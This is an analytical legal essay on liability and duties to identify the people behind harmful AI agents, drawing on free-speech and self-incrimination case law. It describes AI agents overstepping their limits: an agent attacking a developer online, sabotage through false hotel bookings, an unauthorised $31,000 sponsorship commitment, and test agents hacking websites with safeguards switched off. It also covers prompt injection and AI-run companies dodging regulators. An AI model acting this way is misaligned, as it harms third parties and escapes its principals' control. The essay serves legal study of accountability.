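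The notice requirement works less well for agents. Shambaugh could have posted a notice on MJ Rathbun's GitHub page, but the agent would have read it first. Its operator usually told it to deal with comments itself, and so might never have heard about the notice. A company that has the operator's contact details should send the notice instead.

These tests matter little for the false bookings, which are hardly speech. Courts generally demand less evidence when the anonymous person was doing something like sharing music files.

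### Does the Texas pornography case weaken the objection?

Requiring customers to prove their identity before they can use an agent is different from unmasking one of them afterwards. South Korea's Constitutional Court rejected a similar requirement for message boards, but the US Supreme Court approved a type of identity check in *Free Speech Coalition v Paxton* (2025). The Texas law in that case requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, using government ID or transaction records, if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Websites that don't comply can face penalties of $10,000 a day.

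In 2004 the court applied its strictest test to a federal law with a similar purpose. For the Texas law, the six conservative justices used an easier, intermediate test (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). A law passes this test if it advances an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The majority called proving one's age a "modest burden" (Howe, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, 2025). Justice Elena Kagan dissented, warning that a website's operator might sell users' information or be "hacked or subpoenaed" (The 19th, 2025).

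The decision helps supporters of identity checks a little. A government defending a know-your-customer rule for agents could point out that the majority considered showing ID a minor burden. But EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the reasoning covers only certain sexual material, and AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also describes the ruling as narrow. Texas could rely on a long tradition of keeping such material from children, and no comparable tradition exists for agents. Texas also forbids websites to keep the identifying information, whereas a host would have to keep it for the check to be useful.

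A well-designed rule for agents may not have to depend on *Paxton*, because American courts already apply the intermediate test to laws that don't depend on what anyone says. A requirement to verify every customer whose agent can spend money would probably qualify, but a requirement to verify people whose agents write about elections would face something like the test that Ohio's law failed.

### Being made to name yourself

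The right to silence hardly arises when the host names its customer, because the host isn't confessing to anything. American companies can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination anyway. But someone who ran the agent personally, like MJ Rathbun's operator, would have to name themselves. In Britain, a car's keeper who was also driving faces the same problem when the police send a section 172 notice, which requires the keeper to identify the driver.

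Two motorists challenged the duty to name a car's driver before the European Court of Human Rights in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). A camera recorded Gerard O'Halloran's car at 69 mph on a motorway with a temporary 40 mph limit. He admitted that he had been driving, tried unsuccessfully to have the admission excluded from his trial, and received a £100 fine and six penalty points. Idris Francis's car was recorded at 47 mph in a 30 mph zone. He refused to name the driver and received a £750 fine and three penalty points.

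The court had found a violation in every earlier case where a state directly forced a suspect to provide information that might help convict them. This time, for several reasons, it ruled by fifteen votes to two that there was no violation.

1. People who keep and drive cars have accepted a set of rules that exists because cars can cause grave injury. The court took this from Lord Bingham, a British judge, who had compared cars to shotguns in a case about a suspected drunk driver.
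2. The police could ask only who was driving. In an earlier Irish case, suspects had to give a full account of their movements or go to prison.
3. The penalty for refusing was moderate and didn't include prison.
4. Keepers had a defence if they couldn't reasonably have found out who was driving.
5. The prosecution still had to prove the offence, and the driver's identity was only one part of it.

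Judge Pavlovschi, dissenting, thought the last reason was unrealistic. The camera had already proved the speeding, he reasoned, so O'Halloran's statement that he was driving amounted to a confession. He also found it illogical to give speeding drivers less protection than murder suspects. If the need to catch minor offenders justified the rule, he argued, so would the need to catch terrorists.

Judge Myjer objected to the idea that drivers had agreed to the rule, because a waiver of the right to silence must be clear and buying a car isn't a clear waiver. He added that other countries manage without forcing people to answer, for example by presuming that the owner was driving. The Dutch system of fining the owner is one such alternative, and making the deployer pay for an agent's harmful action would also avoid the need for forced answers.

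The American counterpart is the Supreme Court's *California v. Byers* (1971). California required drivers who damaged property in an accident to stop and give their name and address. Jon Byers allegedly caused an accident by overtaking unsafely and then failed to stop. The court ruled against him five to four, but the majority didn't agree on why.

Four justices reasoned that the law was meant to settle claims for damage, not to catch criminals, and that it applied to the public at large. They distinguished it from laws requiring gamblers and members of Communist organisations to register, which singled out people already suspected of crimes. They also thought that giving one's name was a neutral act. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, accepted that drivers faced a real risk of incriminating themselves. He upheld the law because it had a noncriminal purpose, couldn't work without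 self-reporting and demanded little information. Justice Black called it "absolutely fanciful" to deny the risk to Byers, since prosecutors would have to prove that he was the driver.

### Is running an agent like driving a car?

The comparison is strongest where an agent can do serious damage. Lord Bingham's argument depended on the danger of cars, not on the licensing of drivers, so the comparison can still hold even though agents aren't licensed. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows that an agent with hacking skills is dangerous, but an agent that books restaurants isn't obviously so.

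Agent users have also accepted much less than drivers have. By the time of Lord Bingham's judgment, British drivers had lived with the duty to name the driver for more than thirty years. Someone who presses a button in a web browser may not realise that they have started an agent, and there are no rules yet for them to accept. Judge Myjer's objection is therefore stronger for agent users than for drivers. A legislature could partly answer it by requiring a clear notice when a user first lets an agent spend money or run code on other people's computers.

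Naming yourself as an agent's operator is in one respect less incriminating than naming yourself as a driver. O'Halloran's admission left him with almost no defence. An operator who admits to running MJ Rathbun can still say that they never ordered the attack, and a prosecutor would have to prove otherwise. But making the operator also reveal what they had told the agent would be closer to demanding the full account that the Irish suspects had to give. The law should therefore require only the operator's name. Investigators can get the instructions from existing records, which the European court treats more leniently because they don't depend on the suspect's will.

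The penalty is harder to set, because the European court approved section 172 partly on the ground that its penalty was moderate. A £1,000 fine would have no effect on an operator facing a £20,000 claim, but a fine large enough to make the operator comply might be unlawful. A host doesn't incriminate itself by naming a customer, so the law can penalise it more heavily for staying silent.

Under the American reasoning, whether the privilege against self-incrimination applies depends on whom the law covers. A duty on everyone who runs an agent would resemble the rule for California's drivers, but a duty on people who run hacking agents would be more like the rule for gamblers, and the privilege would probably protect them. This is awkward, because the comparison with shotguns works best for hacking agents.

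### Safeguards that would answer the objections

The rulings suggest five safeguards for a duty to name.

1. A judge or another independent reviewer should approve a request before the host gives a victim the name, and look again before anyone reads the agent's instructions. The second review matters more, because the instructions are what would expose someone like the teacher.
2. The victim should have to produce evidence of real harm. Ohio's law failed partly because it covered leaflets that had harmed nobody. The rival's £20,000 loss would qualify, but so should a damaging false statement with no price attached, or the rule would do nothing for Shambaugh.
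3. The host should tell the customer about the request and let them object through a lawyer without being named. It should copy the relevant records first, so that the customer can't respond to the warning by deleting them.
4. Nobody should use the name or the logs for anything except the harm in the request. For operators who have to name themselves, a legislature could also bar prosecutors from using the answer. California already did this in 1971 for reports of accidents that injured or killed someone, and Judge Pavlovschi cited a similar rule in Canada. Shambaugh could then sue the operator, while a prosecutor would need other evidence.
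5. The host should delete its logs after a fixed period. Six months would have been long enough to cover the delay in the Medicare case. If a dispute arises, the host should preserve only the records of the agent involved. The law would have to state this limit expressly, because Wang's order overrode both users' requests and privacy laws, and it covered everyone.

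## Who should be named when nobody ordered the harm?

A host could follow all five safeguards and still name somebody who never asked for the harm. In the false bookings case, the night manager may have told the agent only to bring in more guests. Naming the manager still gives the rival someone to contact, but somebody else may have been better placed to prevent the bookings.

### A harmless goal and a harmful method

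In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that fee, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The organisers knew who he was, but that didn't settle who should bear the cost.

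*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) applies the American test that separates employees from contractors. Heyneman specified only the result he wanted, like someone who hires a contractor and so isn't normally liable. Yao would put liability mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking him. A user who had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts could share the blame.

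Unlike a careless contractor, an AI agent cannot be sued, so excusing the user leaves the victim without compensation unless somebody else has to pay. For the false bookings, the host should pay, because it could have limited how many rooms an agent may book at one hotel. The host should still have to name the customer, because the customer's instruction affects how much the host can fairly recover from them.

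Yao would have courts put four questions to the agent's logs.

1. Had a person given the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harm?
3. Did the harmful step fall within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affected a third party, and did the agent take it without asking?

The second question matters most. Filling a rival's rooms is one way to get more guests, so the logs would probably show a connection. If they showed none, Yao would compare the agent to an employee who abandons the job for private purposes, which lawyers call a "frolic". The user would then owe nothing, and the developer would be liable for a defective design.

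MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh is a mixed case because the operator had authorised the agent to find bugs, answer comments and blog, but apparently not to attack anyone. Yao would examine how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs. Yao also thinks a developer or deployer could be mainly liable if its system let an agent publish damaging claims without review. That argument is less convincing here, because OpenClaw is free software and the operator chose to leave it unattended. The operator was best placed to require approval before each post, so a duty to name the operator suits this case well.

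### An agent misled by someone else's text

Agents read web pages, emails and documents, where a third party can plant text that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. If an outsider had done this to the hotel's agent, the records would lead to the hotel, even though it had done nothing wrong.

Criminal law handles a similar problem with the innocent-agent doctrine. Someone who tricks a nurse into giving a patient poison is guilty of the killing, and the nurse isn't. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) draws on this doctrine, among others, to hold people responsible for what AI systems do. Here the person responsible would be whoever planted the text. To find that person, the rival would need a record of what the agent had read before it made the bookings, and then probably a court order against the website where the text appeared.

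The customer shouldn't avoid being named just by claiming that a stranger misled the agent. A dishonest hotel would make the same claim, and could have planted the misleading text itself. The host's records can show that the agent read the text, but not who wrote it.

The host should pay the rival first, since the outsider may never be found. The host or the model provider could have required the agent to ask for approval before doing anything unusual. This rule is strict, because no such safeguard works every time, but the rival had even less chance of preventing the harm.

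### A task that passes through several owners

*Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can reply that it made a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would map all the people, companies and AI systems involved and how each influenced the next, then use the map to divide responsibility.

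A court can draw such a map only if every company kept records. In the earlier chain from the hotel to a marketing company and then a browsing company, the marketing company was best placed to prevent the harm if its agent chose sabotage. But the browsing company could have noticed hundreds of bookings at one hotel.

A name-or-pay rule suits each step of this chain. Each company would name whoever gave it the task and hand over the instruction it received. A company that couldn't do this would pay as if the task were its own. The marketing company should remain liable even after naming the hotel, because its agent chose the method.

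Agents that copy themselves make the chain longer. Blycha and colleagues propose registering whether an agent may copy itself, how many copies it may make and where they may run. One legal person would answer for the whole collection, and could be liable even for unregistered copies. The rival would then need only one name, however many copies took part. But that person may have little control, because the copies can refer decisions faster than the person can review them.

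### A developer testing its own agents

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had no user to name and was also the party that could have prevented the attack.

As with the Medicare portal, a duty to name someone is little use to victims who don't know they were harmed. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. OpenAI had not noticed at the time. Developers should therefore have to monitor their tests, promptly tell anyone affected and pay for the damage. A commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September does little to ensure this because, according to Görgen, it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

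It would usually be a mistake for a law to also require OpenAI to name the employee who started the test, because the company had decided to switch off some safeguards. There would be a stronger case for naming an employee who had hidden a warning.

### People who lend their names

A host may also name the right account holder and still miss the person in charge, because some people take money to hold accounts for others. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?*, 2026), Arthur Sidney argues that a human's presence doesn't establish control, and that the responsible person needs relevant information, authority and a practical way to intervene. A student who has rented out a passport for someone else's account has none of these.

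Sidney's argument suggests that the host could check names by occasionally asking the account holder to sign in with a physical key, describe what the agent is for and pause it. Someone who had lent their name to a real user in another country would find this difficult, although they might manage it with good coaching.

Lenders could have prevented the harm by refusing, so they should owe part of the loss. They should owe less if they name whoever paid them. Many will have no money to pay it. A host that ignored obvious signs, such as one bank card paying for thirty accounts, should owe the rest.

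### Downloaded models and foreign operators

For some agents, there may be nobody to name. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) calls an agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Someone might set an agent free on purpose, or die while it is still running. Its creator might also be in a country like North Korea, beyond the reach of foreign courts.

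An agent running on a downloaded model at home may still be traceable to its operator, because a court can often order the operator's internet provider to disclose the name. But if the agent's traffic passes through a relay abroad, investigators may be unable to trace it any further.

The operator could most easily have prevented the harm. But a hosting company, payment company or platform that the agent relies on can cut it off without knowing who owns it, so an order to disconnect the agent is more useful here than a duty to name the person behind it.

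Disconnecting an agent doesn't compensate the people it harmed. In Britain, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by untraced drivers. A levy on hosts and model providers could pay for a similar fund. Honest companies would then pay for harm caused by people who had avoided their services, so the fund should probably cover only serious losses.

### Companies that AI runs

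A company is normally easy to name because it appears on a register, but that may not help if an AI runs the company. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) warns that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) adds that the agent would inherit the rights companies already have, such as the right to spend money on elections.

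*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the regulator in court, moves the company's assets to its sister companies and sets up new ones. *Human Indignity* (2018) had already described a hypothetical AI-run company that creates another one to do something illegal and then cease to exist.

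The rival could easily learn such a company's name, but the company might own nothing by the time the rival won in court. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control and responsibility, but admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to fill this role. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that Argentina's bill for AI-run companies goes further, requiring a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. That liability should deter a promoter who has savings, but it would hardly deter someone who has none.

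Arbel and colleagues think AI-run companies could make agents easier to identify. These "A-corps" would have identifiable human owners, and would need a secure digital certificate for any action to count legally as the company's. The owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI managers would also have a reason to obey the law, since paying damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals.

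This incentive works only if the company cannot hide its money. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that making AI systems legal persons could let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts", and that damages are an empty formality if the front owns nothing. The threat of damages does little to deter a company that can transfer its assets to a copy of itself within seconds.

Both sides want identifiable humans behind such a company. The law should therefore require the company to name its owners and whoever controls it, and to carry insurance that its sister companies can't drain. Whoever set up and funded the company could most easily have prevented the harm, so a court should be able to make them pay if the company turns out to be a shell.

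### The worry about scapegoats

Critics of naming rules worry that the person named will take the blame for other people's decisions. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and that this protects the system and its makers.

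Two American driving cases illustrate the worry. After a fatal collision in 2018 with an Uber self-driving test car, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a Tesla driver who pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter after a fatal crash with Autopilot on.

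Federal investigators found that the probable cause of the crash was the Uber driver's failure to watch the road, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. The better complaint is that prosecutors charged only the driver, although Uber had designed the car and the test.

A duty to name could put the night manager in a similar position. The rival would sue the manager because it had the manager's name, even if the host's standing instructions had led the agent to attack competitors.

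Supporters can reply that a named person can still defend the claim, as the night manager could by showing that she had asked only for more guests. But if it would cost her £8,000 to defeat a £20,000 claim, she might pay £5,000 to settle despite having done nothing wrong. The evidence that would clear her is in the host's logs. The reply is therefore convincing only if she receives the relevant records as soon as the host names her, and if naming her doesn't release the host from liability for its own part.

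### Judging the design or the outcome

Scholars disagree about how to assign responsibility when no human gave the harmful instruction. *Operational Agency* proposes that courts infer human fault from how the agent worked, using its goals in place of intent, its predictions in place of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care people had taken. Suppose the logs showed that the agent had predicted that guests would come to its own hotel if a rival was full, and that nothing limited how many rooms it could book. The court could conclude that the host had designed the agent carelessly.

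Yao takes a similar approach but gives developers more specific duties. An agent should describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it, and should periodically check that it is still doing what the user wanted. Whoever controls the logs should keep them in a form that reveals tampering. If the logs are missing or selective, a court could hold that against the party who controls them or require that party to disprove the victim's case.

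*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues that tracing harm back to a human can break down altogether. An agent's behaviour depends partly on chance and partly on its earlier exchanges with users, and it adapts to new situations. Nobody may be able to say whether a harmful choice came from the person or the machine, and a company can then profit from an agent while escaping liability for it. Mukherjee and Chang would replace the search for a cause with strict liability for companies or no-fault compensation in particular industries. The host could then owe the rival £20,000 without anyone deciding what had led to the sabotage. (The same two scholars wrote both papers, and offer *Operational Agency* as a more conservative alternative.)

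Employer liability can't easily cover harm that nobody ordered, because it depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) proposes giving agents legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights, so that they could. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but that comparison gets harder as agents do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A statute that made deployers directly liable would require neither legal duties for agents nor a comparison with humans.

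In many cases, an agent's harmful action can be traced to an instruction. A log may contain a single line telling the agent to make false bookings, which would be enough to establish the source of the harm. The claim that tracing fails is more persuasive for an agent that has run for months and rewritten its own personality file.

It makes more sense to base compensation on the outcome, because otherwise the rival might have to pay experts to interpret logs in a dispute over £20,000. But that approach treats a customer who ordered an attack the same as one who asked for more guests. Courts should judge design and oversight when they set penalties or divide the cost between the host and the customer.

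### What the host should have to disclose

The keeper of a British car has to name one driver. If a host could likewise name only the customer, it could leave out its own part in the harm. But requiring the host to name everyone who had influenced the agent might put the staff who trained the model and the author of every page the agent had read on the list.

A list of roles would be more practical. For the false bookings, the host would identify:

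1. the customer who held the account
2. whoever configured the agent and wrote its standing instructions, including the host itself
3. whoever gave the agent the task, if the host knows
4. the company that supplied the model, and any company whose agent passed on the task or received it.

If the party is a business, the host should name the business first. It should name an employee, such as the night manager, only if the records suggest that the employee ordered the harm or ignored a warning. The host shouldn't have to say who was at fault, because such a requirement would encourage it to blame whoever was least able to object.

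The records should cover the agent's instructions, permissions and approvals, the harmful actions, and what the agent read shortly before them. A judge would review the records before the rival saw the instructions, and everyone on the list would get the parts they needed for their defence.

People who run an agent themselves should still have to give their name but nothing more, because of the right to silence. A victim like Shambaugh would therefore have to look elsewhere for the records.
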